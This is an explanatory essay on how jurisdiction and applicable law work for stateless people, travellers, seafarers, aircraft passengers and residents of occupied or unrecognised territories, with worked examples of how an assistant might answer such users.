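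The treaties support Benhabib on what the law provides. Under the 1954 Convention, being in a country or living there is enough for most of the rights in the table. But Arendt's point about enforcement still holds, because the Convention protects stateless people from expulsion only if they are in the country lawfully, calls for easier naturalisation only "as far as possible", and gives no right to enter a country. Stateless people therefore mainly lose protection and proof. Law still applies to them, but they may struggle to get anyone to apply it in their favour.

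### Which digital rights depend on nationality?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of a person's nationality or place of residence, according to its preamble. Article 3 sets out two main situations in which it applies. The first is when a company processes personal data as part of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the people concerned are. The second is when a company with no EU establishment offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

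Being in a place isn't always enough for its law to apply. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of an American tourist in Europe who uses a news app aimed only at the US market. The GDPR does not cover the app's use of that tourist's data.

Rights against governments more often depend on citizenship. The table shows how a stateless woman who lives in Lisbon would fare.

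| Right | Who has it | Does she have it? |
|---|---|---|
| To see or delete the data that a chatbot company serving the EU holds on her (GDPR) | People in the EU, among others, subject to exceptions | Yes |
| To see US federal records about her (Privacy Act of 1974) | US citizens and permanent residents | No |
| To sue US agencies over certain records that they received from Europe (Judicial Redress Act of 2015) | Citizens of designated countries, including Portugal | No, though a Portuguese neighbour does |
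| To sign a European citizens' initiative online | EU citizens old enough to take part | No |

The third row gives a clear example of what she has lost. The same Portuguese authority may have sent her data and her neighbour's to the same American database, but only the neighbour has a nationality that the American statute covers.

### Identity and age checks

An AI service can exclude people without papers even where the law gives them the same rights as everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through its developer platform. Someone in the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country. The check requires a document, not citizenship, so a stateless programmer with a German travel document might pass it, but one with no papers could not.

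OpenAI's age checks for ChatGPT are less strict. The company estimates users' ages and gives those it judges to be minors a more restricted version. Adults it misjudges can correct this with a selfie or an identity document. The selfie option helps people without papers, but software that estimates age from a face can easily be off by a few years. A 19-year-old who looks 16 and has no identity document may therefore be left with the restricted version.

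Needing a phone number can also be an obstacle, because some online services ask for one at sign-up and many countries require identification to buy a SIM card. In 2017 Bangladesh barred mobile operators from selling SIM cards to Rohingya refugees, who had no national identity cards.

Software can fail to handle even valid papers. The international passport standard uses the nationality code XXA for stateless people. A form that accepts only ordinary country codes will reject it, much as Anthropic's location settings reject country codes they don't support.

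UNHCR warns that national digital identity systems may worsen exclusion unless governments design them with stateless people in mind, because the same missing documents can keep people out of the new system. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many stateless people AI companies turn away through their checks. A company could reduce the number by accepting stateless people's travel documents and residence permits, and by asking only for proof of age when it needs nothing else.

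### Can she marry and register the birth?

Suppose a woman in Ipoh, Perak, tells an assistant that she is stateless and pregnant. She asks whether she can marry the baby's father and register the birth where she lives.

If the assistant asks for her nationality, it will learn little and may give her wrong advice. The answer "none" doesn't identify any country's law. If she mentions that her grandparents came from India, the assistant may explain Indian marriage law or send her to the Indian High Commission for a certificate it has no reason to issue. If she says "Malaysian" because she was born there, the assistant may tell her to bring an identity card she has never had. Asking where she lives would settle the main point, that Malaysian law governs both the marriage and the registration.

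Malaysia has not joined the 1954 Convention, but in the Perak family's case its Court of Appeal held that the Law Reform (Marriage and Divorce) Act 1976 covers every person living in Malaysia. The Act does not require an identity card or bar stateless people from marrying, and the government had stated in a 2021 circular that identity documents were not a condition of registration. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government let the deadline for an appeal pass in December 2025.

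The woman can therefore probably marry if she isn't Muslim. The 1976 Act doesn't apply to Muslims, who marry under the Islamic law of their state, so the assistant needs to ask about her religion or cover both cases. It should also warn her that a registrar may still ask for a card. The family's lawyer, Shugan Raman, urged officials to bring their procedures into line with the ruling, which suggests that some hadn't done so. She would do well to take a copy of the judgment with her.

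Registering the birth doesn't give the baby citizenship. A birth certificate records where a child was born and to whom, which can help to prove nationality later. The Perak family already had birth certificates, and after winning their case they needed the certificates updated to show their citizenship.

If the baby's father is Malaysian and the couple register their marriage before the birth, the child can inherit his citizenship. If they don't, the child will normally take the mother's status. IMI Daily's *Court Rules Malaysian Fathers Cannot Pass Citizenship to Children Born Out of* describes a woman, J, who lost such a case. The Home Ministry had refused her citizenship four times without giving reasons, and she was about to turn 30 with no nationality. The assistant's most useful advice to the woman in Ipoh may therefore be to register the marriage before her due date.

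| Fact | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Where she lives | Which country's law governs the marriage and the registration |
| Whether she or the father is Muslim | Which Malaysian marriage law applies |
| Whether the father is Malaysian | Whether the baby can inherit citizenship from him |
| Whether they register the marriage before the birth | Whether the father's citizenship passes to the baby |
| Which papers she has | How much trouble she may have at the registry |
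| Where her mother and grandmother were born, and to whom | Whether she may already be Malaysian, as Kamaladevi was |

The nationality that matters is mainly the father's, and only for the baby's citizenship. The mother's matters if the last row shows that she has a Malaysian parent, in which case she may need a lawyer more than she needs to set a wedding date.

The same stateless person would need different advice in another country. In Tajikistan, a 2025 law allows late registration of a birth at the request of medical or guardianship authorities, even if the parents have no identity documents. In Germany, a registrar can record the birth with a note that the mother has not proved her identity.

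## Which law applies at sea, in the air and in airport transit?

The law that applies to a person, stateless or not, usually depends on where they are. On or above the high seas, which are no country's territory, states use the registration of the ship or aircraft instead. An airport's transit area is ordinary territory of the country the airport is in. Ordinary travellers are more likely to be subject to more than one country's law than to none, because some of their home country's law still applies to them abroad.

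### Ships and their flags

The main rules for ships are in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, a United Nations treaty that about 170 states have joined. The United States has not joined, but accepts most of it as customary law. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly, and only that state has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. The flag state must apply its own law to the ship, its master and its crew in administrative, technical and social matters, and must regulate labour conditions on board. If a cook from Ukraine assaults a deckhand from India on a Liberian ship in the mid-Atlantic, Liberia can prosecute the cook.

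A ship may not change its flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes, so the flag is a much more stable guide to the applicable law than the ship's position. But it is a poor guide to who will enforce that law. The treaty requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register thousands of ships whose owners are elsewhere. *Ship Registration*, a handbook for maritime lawyers, acknowledges that it is difficult in practice to make flag states take responsibility for their ships.

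Judges disagree about how exclusive the flag state's jurisdiction is. In 1998 Italy ordered the seizure of the *Norstar*, a Panama-flagged tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in 2019, by 15 votes to 7, that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation. The majority held that a state may not extend its criminal law to lawful activities on a foreign ship on the high seas, even without enforcing it there. The dissenters thought Italy was prosecuting smuggling and tax offences on its own territory.

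Some countries' laws apply to their nationals even on foreign ships. After a collision on the high seas, both the flag state and an officer's own country may prosecute the officer. American law also covers crimes by or against US nationals on foreign ships sailing to or from US ports, as far as international law permits. An American assaulted on a Bahamas-registered cruise from Miami can therefore report it to the FBI. An assistant that mentioned only Bahamian law would leave out the more useful part of the answer.

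### Closer to the coast

Coastal states have rights over fish, minerals and some other matters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Under the United Nations treaty, the flag state still has jurisdiction there over most of what happens on board.

The coastal state's territory extends up to 12 nautical miles out. If a foreign ship is only passing through these waters, the coastal state "should not" board it to make an arrest over a crime committed on board during the passage. There are four exceptions: the crime affects the coastal state, it disturbs the peace of the country or good order at sea, the master or the flag state's consul asks for help, or the arrest is necessary to suppress drug trafficking. The second exception is vague enough to cover many crimes. The treaty is stricter about crimes committed before the ship arrived. If the ship comes from a foreign port and doesn't enter internal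 waters, the coastal state generally "may not" act on those crimes.

A ship in port has no such protection. It is in the state's internal waters, and permanent harbour works count as part of the coast, under articles 8 and 11 in the Centre for International Law's *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2015). In 1886 a Belgian sailor named Wildenhus killed a crewmate below deck on a Belgian steamship at a dock in Jersey City. Belgium's consul claimed jurisdiction, but the US Supreme Court let New Jersey try him. Port authorities usually leave minor matters of shipboard discipline to the master and the flag state, as a courtesy or under a treaty, but they can prosecute a killing themselves.

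### Ships with no nationality

A ship can lack a nationality because nobody registered it or its registration has lapsed. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience may also be treated as having no nationality. On the high seas, a warship may board a ship without a nationality, which it can't normally do to a foreign ship.

States disagree about what they may do next. The United States prosecutes drug smugglers it finds on such vessels, even if neither the drugs nor the crew have any link to America. Other governments and many scholars think that a state with a right to board still needs some further connection to the crime before it may prosecute.

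A ship without a nationality on the high seas, unlike a stateless person on land, lacks the link that normally decides which law applies. It also has no state that could object to others interfering with it. Its crew keep any nationalities they have, so their home countries may still apply criminal law to them.

### Aircraft and the state where they land

In 1948 two passengers on a flight from San Juan to New York got drunk on rum and started fighting, and one of them, Cordova, bit the pilot. A federal judge found that he had done it but could not convict him, because the relevant American law covered ships on the high seas but not planes above them. Congress closed that gap in 1952.

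The Tokyo Convention of 1963, published as the United Nations' *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1969), gives the state that registered an aircraft jurisdiction over offences on board, wherever the plane is. Other states may also apply their criminal law, for example because the plane was in their airspace, but they can interfere with the flight only in certain cases, such as when the offender or victim is their national or permanent resident.

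This still left a practical problem on landing. In *Session 4*, a training presentation for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, Opolot (2026) gives the example of a passenger who becomes unruly over the Indian Ocean on a South African plane flying from Johannesburg to Addis Ababa. If the captain turns back, South African police can deal with the passenger. If the captain flies on, South Africa still has jurisdiction, but the passenger lands in Ethiopia, where the police may have no power to bring charges. According to IATA's *Unruly Passengers* (2024), airlines gave this as the reason prosecutions did not go ahead in around 60 per cent of unruly-passenger cases. IATA is the airlines' trade association and campaigns to change the rule, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

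The Montreal Protocol of 2014, in force since January 2020, adds two states that can prosecute: the state where the plane lands with the suspect still on board and, if the airline has leased the plane without a crew, the operator's state. The second matters because leasing companies often register planes far from where they fly. According to ICAO's *Consolidated Text of the Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed* (2014), the landing state must consider whether the act is also an offence in the operator's state, which gives passengers some protection against a law they had no reason to know about.

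Nearly every state has joined the Tokyo Convention, which had 188 parties in February 2026, but Verdragenbank's *Protocol to amend the Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts committed* lists only 63 parties to the Protocol, including Italy, which joined in July 2026. South Africa is a party but Ethiopia isn't, so the Protocol would not help the police in Addis Ababa. China and India have signed without ratifying, and the United States and the United Kingdom are not on the list. But British and American statutes cover many offences on foreign planes heading to those countries, so police in a country that isn't on the list may still be able to act.

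A passenger who asks an assistant about an incident on board can usually name the airline and the destination. Those two facts are most of what the assistant needs to work out which law applies, and they are more reliable than the plane's IP address.

Jurisdiction can also depend on nationality instead of territory. Seven states claim land in Antarctica, and most others recognise none of the claims. Under the Antarctic Treaty, observers and exchange scientists are subject to the jurisdiction of their own country while they work there. On the International Space Station, each partner state has jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals, so an Italian astronaut who hit a colleague in the Japanese laboratory could face trial in Italy.

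### The international zone of an airport

Passengers in an airport's international zone have left one country and not yet passed passport control in another. Immigration law may treat them as not having entered, but they are physically in the country and the rest of its law applies to them. In December 2002, police at Singapore's Changi Airport found heroin on Nguyen Tuong Van, an Australian changing planes on his way from Cambodia to Melbourne. Singapore tried him under its own drug law and hanged him in 2005.

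In *Amuur v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the international zone at Paris-Orly airport was French territory, despite its name. Four members of a Somali family had flown there from Damascus in March 1992 to seek asylum. French police held them for 20 days in the airport and a converted part of a nearby hotel, then sent them back to Syria. Two days later, a French court ruled that holding them had been unlawful. The government argued before the European Court that the family had been free to leave for Syria at any time. The Court replied that this freedom meant little if no other country would offer comparable protection. It found that France had violated their right to liberty, because French rules at the time gave people in the zone too little access to courts and lawyers.

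The Court tested that reasoning in two judgments of 21 November 2019. In *Z.A. and Others v Russia*, four men from Iraq, Syria, Somalia and the Palestinian territories had each spent between five months and almost two years in the transit zone of Moscow's Sheremetyevo Airport. They slept on the floor of a noisy, constantly lit boarding area without showers. The Court found that Russia had unlawfully deprived them of liberty and subjected them to degrading treatment. In *Ilias and Ahmed v Hungary*, two Bangladeshi men had spent 23 days in a fenced transit zone at Röszke, on Hungary's land border with Serbia. The Court found no deprivation of liberty, but it did find that Hungary had broken the ban on inhuman treatment by removing them to Serbia without properly assessing the risks there.

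The cases differ in whether the men could realistically leave. The two at Röszke could walk back into Serbia, which was bound by the Refugee Convention. Leaving Sheremetyevo required a ticket, an airline willing to carry them and probably a visa. The distinction can be criticised because a man who walked back to Serbia risked losing his asylum claim in Hungary. The EU's Court of Justice gave weight to that risk in 2020, when it ruled that keeping asylum seekers at Röszke was detention under EU law. None of these courts doubted that the zones were part of Russia or Hungary.

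An assistant should therefore apply Russian law when answering someone stuck at Sheremetyevo, including any special rules for people who haven't passed passport control. Telling them that no country's law applies in the transit area would be wrong, and could persuade someone in detention that they had no court to go to.

### What changes when someone travels

On arrival, a traveller becomes subject to local criminal law and most local public law, such as traffic rules. The law of their home usually still governs their marriage, legal capacity and income tax. The table shows how this would work for a married South Korean couple who live in Seoul and are spending three weeks in Toronto.

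| Their question | Whose law matters |
|---|---|
| Can we turn right at a red light? | Ontario's |
| Can we smoke cannabis? | Canada's and Ontario's, which allow it from the age of 19, and South Korea's, which forbids it to citizens even abroad |
| Are we still married? | South Korea's, plus that of the place where they married if it was elsewhere |
| Where do we pay tax on our salaries? | South Korea's |
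| Who pays if the hire car breaks down? | Usually Ontario's, under the rental contract |

The cannabis answer is an exception to the rule that an assistant should ask for the user's location rather than their nationality. Canadian police would ignore the couple, but South Korea could prosecute them when they got home, and its officials have publicly warned citizens about this. Singapore has a similar law. An assistant can tell visitors to Toronto that a few countries punish their citizens for using drugs abroad, without asking for anyone's nationality.

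Capacity means the legal ability to do things such as sign a binding contract. Suppose an 18-year-old from British Columbia, where adulthood begins at 19, buys a motorbike on holiday in Berlin. German courts judge her capacity by the law of her habitual residence, so she counts as a minor. But EU law protects a seller who neither knew this nor should have known, so she would probably have to keep the motorbike.

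A foreign country doesn't have to recognise everything that home law provides. Two Spanish women remain married under Spanish law while on holiday in Indonesia, but an Indonesian hospital may refuse to treat one as the other's next of kin.

### Between one home and the next

Habitual residence works well for someone on a two-week holiday, who clearly still lives at home, but badly for people who spend months on the move, such as remote workers who change country every few weeks or families crossing several countries to seek asylum.

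In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person can lose a habitual residence in a single day by leaving for good, but needs an appreciable time to gain a new one, and so might have none in between. Its successor, the UK Supreme Court, was more reluctant to accept that result in 2016, in a case about a girl whose mother had taken her to Pakistan. The majority reasoned that a child's ties to the old country normally weaken only as ties to the new one grow. They held that the girl was still habitually resident in England when the case began, ten days after she left, but accepted that a child could occasionally have no habitual residence. Both cases concerned children, and adults who drift between countries for a year are more likely to be without one.

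Some laws provide for people who have no clear habitual residence. Under the 1996 Hague Convention on protecting children, if nobody can establish a child's habitual residence, the country where the child is present has jurisdiction. The same rule covers refugee children and others displaced by disturbances in their country. For matters such as inheritance, English law instead uses domicile, which everyone has. A programmer who left Leeds for good and has since spent two months each in Lisbon, Bangkok and Medellín may have no habitual residence, but still has an English domicile.

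If an assistant asks this programmer "Where do you live?", he may have no truthful answer. The assistant would learn more by asking where he last had a settled home, when he left, and whether he plans to stay where he is now. In an urgent case, such as a medical emergency or an arrest, his present location is enough.

### A seafarer with unpaid wages

Suppose a Filipino engineer on a Panama-flagged cargo ship docked in Singapore tells an assistant that he hasn't received his wages. A Greek company owns the ship, and he got the job through an agency in Manila.

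At least four sources of law could help him, and they don't exclude one another. The Maritime Labour Convention, a 2006 treaty, sets minimum standards for seafarers. Panama, Singapore and the Philippines have joined it, and each applies it through its own law.

| Source of law | What it could do for him | What the assistant should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Flag: Panama | Panama must regulate pay and conditions on its ships, and its maritime authority takes complaints | Is the ship still on Panama's register? |
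| Port: Singapore | Its officials can inspect the ship, and its courts can arrest it to secure a wage claim | When does the ship sail? |
| Contract: probably Philippine law | The standard contract for Filipino seafarers chooses Philippine law, which makes the Manila agency liable alongside the owner | Who signed the contract, and which law does it name? |
| Maritime Labour Convention | Owners must pay at least monthly, and must have insurance or other security in case they abandon a crew | How many months are unpaid, and is it a fishing boat? |

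The sailing date is the most urgent question because once the ship leaves, Singapore's officials can't inspect it and its courts can't arrest it. The engineer can still complain to Panama or sue the agency in Manila next month. Arrest is a strong remedy because the ship itself is security for the wages. The crew's wage claim ranks ahead of the bank's mortgage and normally survives a private sale.

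The number of unpaid months matters because an owner who has cut ties with a crew, including by not paying them for at least two months, may count as having abandoned them. The insurer must then cover up to four months of unpaid wages and the journey home. A certificate displayed on board where the crew can see it should name the insurer. The Convention does not cover fishing boats.

His nationality matters only because it probably determined which standard contract he signed. A Ukrainian shipmate with the same unpaid wages could rely on the same Panamanian, Singaporean and treaty rules, but might have a contract under another country's law and no agency in Manila to sue.

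If he is worried about losing his job, the assistant can also tell him that the Convention forbids retaliation against seafarers who complain and requires port officials to keep the source of a complaint confidential. He could also contact an inspector from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that helps crews with wage claims. Whichever law governs his claim, he should photograph his contract and pay records before the ship sails, and should not sign anything that says he has received the money.

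## Whose law applies where control of territory is contested?

International law has rules for places such as northern Cyprus and Crimea, where two governments claim the right to make law. The law in force before a takeover should mostly stay in force, and other states must not treat an unlawful takeover as lawful. They can still accept many everyday acts of the authority in control, such as registering a marriage, because refusing would mainly hurt the people who live there. Courts disagree about how far that exception extends beyond births, deaths and marriages.

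### Title, control and effect

Arguments about contested territories often confuse title, control and effect. Title is the lawful right to a territory. Control means running its police, courts and registries in practice. Effect is how someone elsewhere, such as a foreign court or registrar, will treat a rule or document from the territory.

Most states hold that Ukraine has title to Crimea, but Russia controls it. A registrar in Munich who needs a child's date of birth may be given a birth certificate that a Russian-run registry in Simferopol, Crimea, issued in 2020. The registrar has to decide only whether to give the certificate effect, and can do so without accepting Russia's title. Benchmarks on disputed borders test models on title or control, so they don't test what the child's family would ask, which is whether the certificate will be accepted in Germany.

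A government that controls territory without legal title to it still has duties there. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court, advised that South Africa remained answerable for how it used its power in Namibia after losing the right to govern there, because a state's liability depends on physical control of the territory.

### What an occupier may change

Territory is occupied once foreign armed forces have it under effective control, as the international lawyer Mačák explains. This is true whatever the occupier calls the situation, and even if there is no armed resistance. Foreign troops who are there with the government's consent are not occupiers.

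The occupier has to govern without being sovereign. Its main duty is to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented" (article 43 of the Hague Regulations, attached to the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, 1907). Existing law on marriage, contracts and land should therefore stay in force. But the occupier could suspend a statute that required every man in an occupied town to join the army fighting the occupier.

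The Fourth Geneva Convention, a 1949 treaty on protecting civilians in war, is more specific about criminal law. Under article 64, existing criminal law stays in force, and the occupier may repeal or suspend a provision only if it threatens the occupier's security or obstructs the Convention's application. New rules must be essential to the occupier's duties under the Convention, to orderly government, or to the security of its forces and administration. Under article 65, new criminal rules take effect only after the occupier has published them in the residents' language, and they can't apply to earlier acts. A night curfew after sniper attacks would probably pass these tests, but a law against keeping one's old passport would not.

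Article 64 mentions only penal law, but most lawyers apply similar limits to new civil laws. The limits are flexible. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, lists the population's wellbeing during a prolonged occupation among the reasons for which an occupier may change the law. Long occupations need some exception of this kind, since a town still governed by the statutes of 1967 would have no rules for mobile networks. But an occupier can also cite wellbeing as a respectable reason for almost any reform. *Preoccupied with occupation*, a history of article 43 published in the Red Cross's law journal, describes attempts by many occupying powers and scholars to justify exceptions to that article.

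### Crimea and the West Bank

Russia applied its own law in Crimea immediately after signing a treaty of accession in March 2014, because it now considered the peninsula Russian. In June 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this violated the laws of war, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *ECHR unanimously recognizes application of Russian legislation in occupied Crimea as illegal* (2024). The Court found that Russia had a duty to respect the Ukrainian law already in force, according to the Kyiv Independent's *European Court of Human Rights finds Russia guilty of violating human rights*. It did not rule on whether the annexation was legal. Miklasová (2024), in *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)*, calls the judgment a significant victory for Ukraine, but points out that Russia was by then no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

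A year later, the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result for eastern Ukraine. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it held that neither Russian law nor the legal acts of the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics gave a valid legal basis for what the authorities did there.

In the West Bank, which Israel captured from Jordan in 1967, the law that applies to a person depends on who they are as well as where they are. A Palestinian in Ramallah may be subject to Jordanian statutes from before 1967, Palestinian Authority laws and Israeli military orders. Israel applies much of its own law to Israeli settlers. If a Palestinian and a settler are accused of throwing stones at the same junction, the Palestinian normally faces a military court and the settler a civilian one.

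The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* treats the West Bank and East Jerusalem as occupied territory. The judges found, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful. They also found that nothing in article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention justified extending Israeli law there, according to Law for Palestine's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice*. Israel regards the West Bank as disputed rather than occupied and rejects the opinion, which is not binding. The opinion did not change which permits inspectors will ask a shopkeeper in East Jerusalem to show.

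### Namibia and the duty not to recognise

South Africa governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to leave. It also advised, by 11 votes to 4, that other UN members must not do anything that implied South Africa's rule there was lawful. They were not to sign treaties in which South Africa claimed to act for Namibia, send consuls to Namibia, or enter into economic dealings that might entrench South Africa's control.

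Without exceptions, this rule would have stopped other states from recognising marriages registered under South African administration in Namibia. The Court therefore wrote that the invalidity of South Africa's acts did not extend to those, "such as, for instance, the registration of births, deaths and marriages", whose effects others could ignore only to the inhabitants' detriment. Lawyers call this the Namibia exception. The words "for instance" leave the list open to other acts if ignoring them would harm the inhabitants.

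Governments and judges in the case suggested what else might belong on the list. The United States argued that an ordinary contract for the sale of goods should also stay valid. Judge de Castro would have accepted land registry entries and civil court judgments, but not concessions or dealings in public property. On that view, other states would recognise a Namibian's title to a house but not a mining company's licence from Pretoria.

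Under the Court's 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territory, all states have a similar duty not to recognise the situation as legal or help maintain it. *The unlawful presence of the State of Israel in the Occupied Palestinian* (Pearls and Irritations, 2024) reprints the passage. A state can meet this duty and still accept the birth certificate of a child born in East Jerusalem.

### Must residents use the courts of an unlawful authority?

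Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a coup by supporters of union with Greece. Turkish Cypriot leaders declared the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus (TRNC) in 1983, and only Turkey recognises it. In *Cyprus v Turkey* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether residents with a human rights complaint should first try the northern courts, as applicants normally must in their own country.

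The Republic of Cyprus argued that its law still applied in the north and that the courts there were not "established by law". The majority disagreed, relying on the Namibia opinion. "Life goes on in the territory concerned for its inhabitants", they wrote, and a lack of courts would hurt the Greek Cypriots who had stayed there as well as the Turkish Cypriots. They also found the Republic's case inconsistent, since it blamed Turkey for providing no remedies in the north while insisting that any remedy there would be void.

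Six judges dissented on this point. Judge Palm, writing for them, accepted that foreign courts might recognise a northern divorce or custody order, but objected to requiring people to use courts they had good reason to distrust. The Greek Cypriots in question had not been allowed to travel more than three miles from their homes, and Palm doubted the same authorities would offer them a fair hearing. Judge Marcus-Helmons added that the Namibia exception exists to help residents, but the majority had used it to put another obstacle in front of them.

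Nine years later, in *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights went further. The eight applications concerned property in the north whose Greek Cypriot owners had lost possession in 1974 and lived elsewhere. The Court conceded that their situation differed from that of Namibia's inhabitants, because their daily lives did not depend on northern institutions. It still required them to apply to a property commission in the north before coming to Strasbourg, mainly to "avoid a vacuum" in which nobody protected people's rights locally. By then the commission had concluded 85 cases, mostly by paying compensation, and had returned property to four applicants. The Court insisted that the owners had not lost their title, but warned that a title could lose its practical consequences over time.

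*Demopoulos* also endorsed earlier rulings that a northern police officer's arrest of a Greek Cypriot, and a criminal trial in a northern court, could be lawful under the human rights convention. Arrests and trials go far beyond registering births, and these rulings are hard to reconcile with the later judgments on Crimea and eastern Ukraine, in which the same Court refused to treat the occupiers' law as a valid basis. One difference is that the northern Cypriot courts closely resembled those that existed before 1974, while Russia replaced Ukrainian law wholesale. A lawyer advising someone in a newly occupied place could not safely rely on either line of cases alone.

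### English courts and governments that Britain doesn't recognise

Traditionally, English courts could not give effect to the acts of a state that the government had not recognised, because courts and government had to speak with one voice. In *MM v NA (Declaration as to Marital Status)*, the High Court judge Roberts (2020) traced how an exception for private life developed. In a 1967 case involving East Germany, Lord Wilberforce suggested that courts might accept everyday acts and private rights "in the interests of justice and common sense". He left the point open because he didn't need it to decide the case.

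*Adams v Adams* (1970) shows the effect of having no such exception. A woman had divorced in Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white-minority government had declared independence in 1965. She wanted to remarry in England, but the court refused to recognise her divorce because the Rhodesian judge's appointment was not lawful under British legislation.

In *Hesperides Hotels* (1978), two companies whose hotels in Kyrenia had been in territory held by Turkish forces since 1974 sued people in London who were promoting holidays there. They lost because English courts could not hear claims of trespass to land abroad. Lord Denning added that he would recognise the laws of whoever effectively controlled a territory, at least on day-to-day matters such as marriages, divorces and leases. The decision did not depend on that remark, so later judges were not bound by it, and in 2000 one of them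 refused to recognise a divorce from northern Cyprus.

The High Court changed its approach in *Emin v Yeldag* (2002). One Pump Court's *Emin v Yeldag*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, describes how a husband had obtained a divorce in northern Cyprus and his former wife wanted a share of property in the United Kingdom. Recognition of the divorce helped her, because the English statute she relied on was for people who had already divorced overseas. The judge treated Cyprus as one country containing two territories with separate legal systems, which let him recognise the northern divorce without recognising a northern state. The Attorney General supported the result.

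In 2009 the High Court refused to apply the exception to northern Cypriot rules on international air travel because they were public in nature, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2010. English courts may therefore recognise a divorce granted in northern Cyprus, but there are still no direct flights there from England.

Courts have treated land differently again. David and Linda Orams, a British couple, built a villa in northern Cyprus on land that belonged to Meletis Apostolides, a Greek Cypriot who had fled in 1974. A court in the Republic of Cyprus ordered them to demolish it and pay damages. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal enforced that judgment under EU rules that still applied in Britain. English courts have therefore given effect to both a northern court's decision about a marriage and a southern court's decision about land in the north.

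In the 2020 case, Roberts applied the exception to Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991 but was not recognised by Britain. A couple who had married in Hargeisa in 2013 and settled in England offered to marry again, but the registrar refused because they might already be married. The Foreign Office said that accepting the marriage would not imply any closer political relationship with Somaliland, and Roberts declared the marriage valid.

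Hong Kong's highest court used similar reasoning in 2000, when it gave effect to a Taiwanese bankruptcy order even though Beijing does not recognise Taiwan's government. The court required the order to concern private rights, to be consistent with justice, common sense and the needs of law and order, and not to be contrary to public policy.

### Ukraine's approach to documents from occupied areas

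The government that has lost control faces a harder choice than a foreign court, because accepting the occupier's acts could weaken its own claim to the territory. Ukraine's April 2014 law on its temporarily occupied territory declares the occupying authorities' acts invalid. Later amendments exempted documents that confirm a birth or death, which relatives can attach to an application for a Ukrainian certificate. Since 2016, Ukrainian courts have had an urgent procedure for establishing the fact of a birth or death in occupied territory.

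Ukraine in effect treats documents issued by the occupying authorities as evidence of the events they record. A baby's birth in Simferopol is a fact regardless of who runs the registry there, and Ukraine can record it in its own registry. Divorce doesn't fit this approach so easily, because in most legal systems a couple stays married until an authority grants a divorce. Ukraine has amended these rules more than once, so an assistant should check the current text before telling anyone whether a marriage or divorce document from Crimea will be useful in Kyiv.

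### The argument over giving effect

Refusing legal effect to an occupier's acts has a serious purpose, because an occupier that wants to keep territory gains a little each time a foreign authority treats its courts and registries as normal. F. A. Mann, a leading international lawyer, argued that partial recognition contradicts the policy of non-recognition and that the lawful government could fairly take offence at it. He also thought England would be applying a double standard if it accepted for other countries' lost territory what it had refused for its own. He expected hardship to individuals to be rare and temporary.

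Northern Cyprus has proved him wrong about hardship. Its separate administration has lasted for more than fifty years, and people have been born, married, divorced and buried under it. In a 1987 case about Ciskei, a South African "homeland" that Britain did not recognise, Lord Donaldson wrote that treating a government as "without law" was very different from treating the inhabitants as "outlaws" who could not effectively marry or buy goods on credit.

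The two sides are closer on family matters than their language suggests. Judge Palm accepted that foreign courts could recognise divorces granted in the north, and Ukraine uses the occupier's birth records even while at war. The sides disagree far more about property, criminal trials and forcing people to use the new courts.

Land is especially difficult because the test of harm to the inhabitants may not produce an answer. A title deed issued in northern Cyprus may protect a family who have lived in a house since 1975, and whose own home is in the south, but it also shuts out the family who fled the house in 1974. Recognising a marriage rarely takes anything from anyone else, which is a good reason to accept marriages more readily than land transfers.

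### Occupied, unrecognised and fought-over territory

A government can be unrecognised without having been set up by an occupier. No foreign army controls Somaliland, so the law of occupation doesn't restrict what its parliament may enact. Northern Cyprus is usually treated as both occupied and unrecognised, although Turkey denies that it is an occupier.

| | Occupied | Unrecognised, with no foreign occupier | Fought over |
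|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Crimea | Somaliland | A front-line town in Ukraine |
| Who is in control | Foreign forces | A local government | Nobody securely |
| Law that ought to apply | Earlier law, with limited changes | Disputed between the local government and the state that claims the territory | The existing law of the state, alongside the laws of war |
| Law that residents meet | Often the occupier's own | The local government's | Emergency orders, if anyone can enforce them |
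| What to ask a resident | Which authority will need to accept the document or act? | Does another country need to accept it? | Who holds your street today? |

The competing laws may not differ much. Somaliland still uses the Somali civil and penal codes, according to the expert in Roberts's case. Both parts of Cyprus still use versions of a criminal code that Britain introduced when it ruled the island. An assistant should check whether two governments' rules conflict before it warns a user that they do.

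When territory is being fought over, it can be unclear when occupation begins. JFJFP's *What ARE the laws of occupation?*, a page on the site of a British campaign group, describes two readings. The wider one, which the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested in 1958, is that advancing troops could already have an occupier's duties towards the people they meet during an invasion. The narrower one is that those duties begin only when the army has enough authority to carry them all out. The difference matters much more to someone whom soldiers detain on the first morning than to someone who wants to register a house, since the registry will be shut under either reading.

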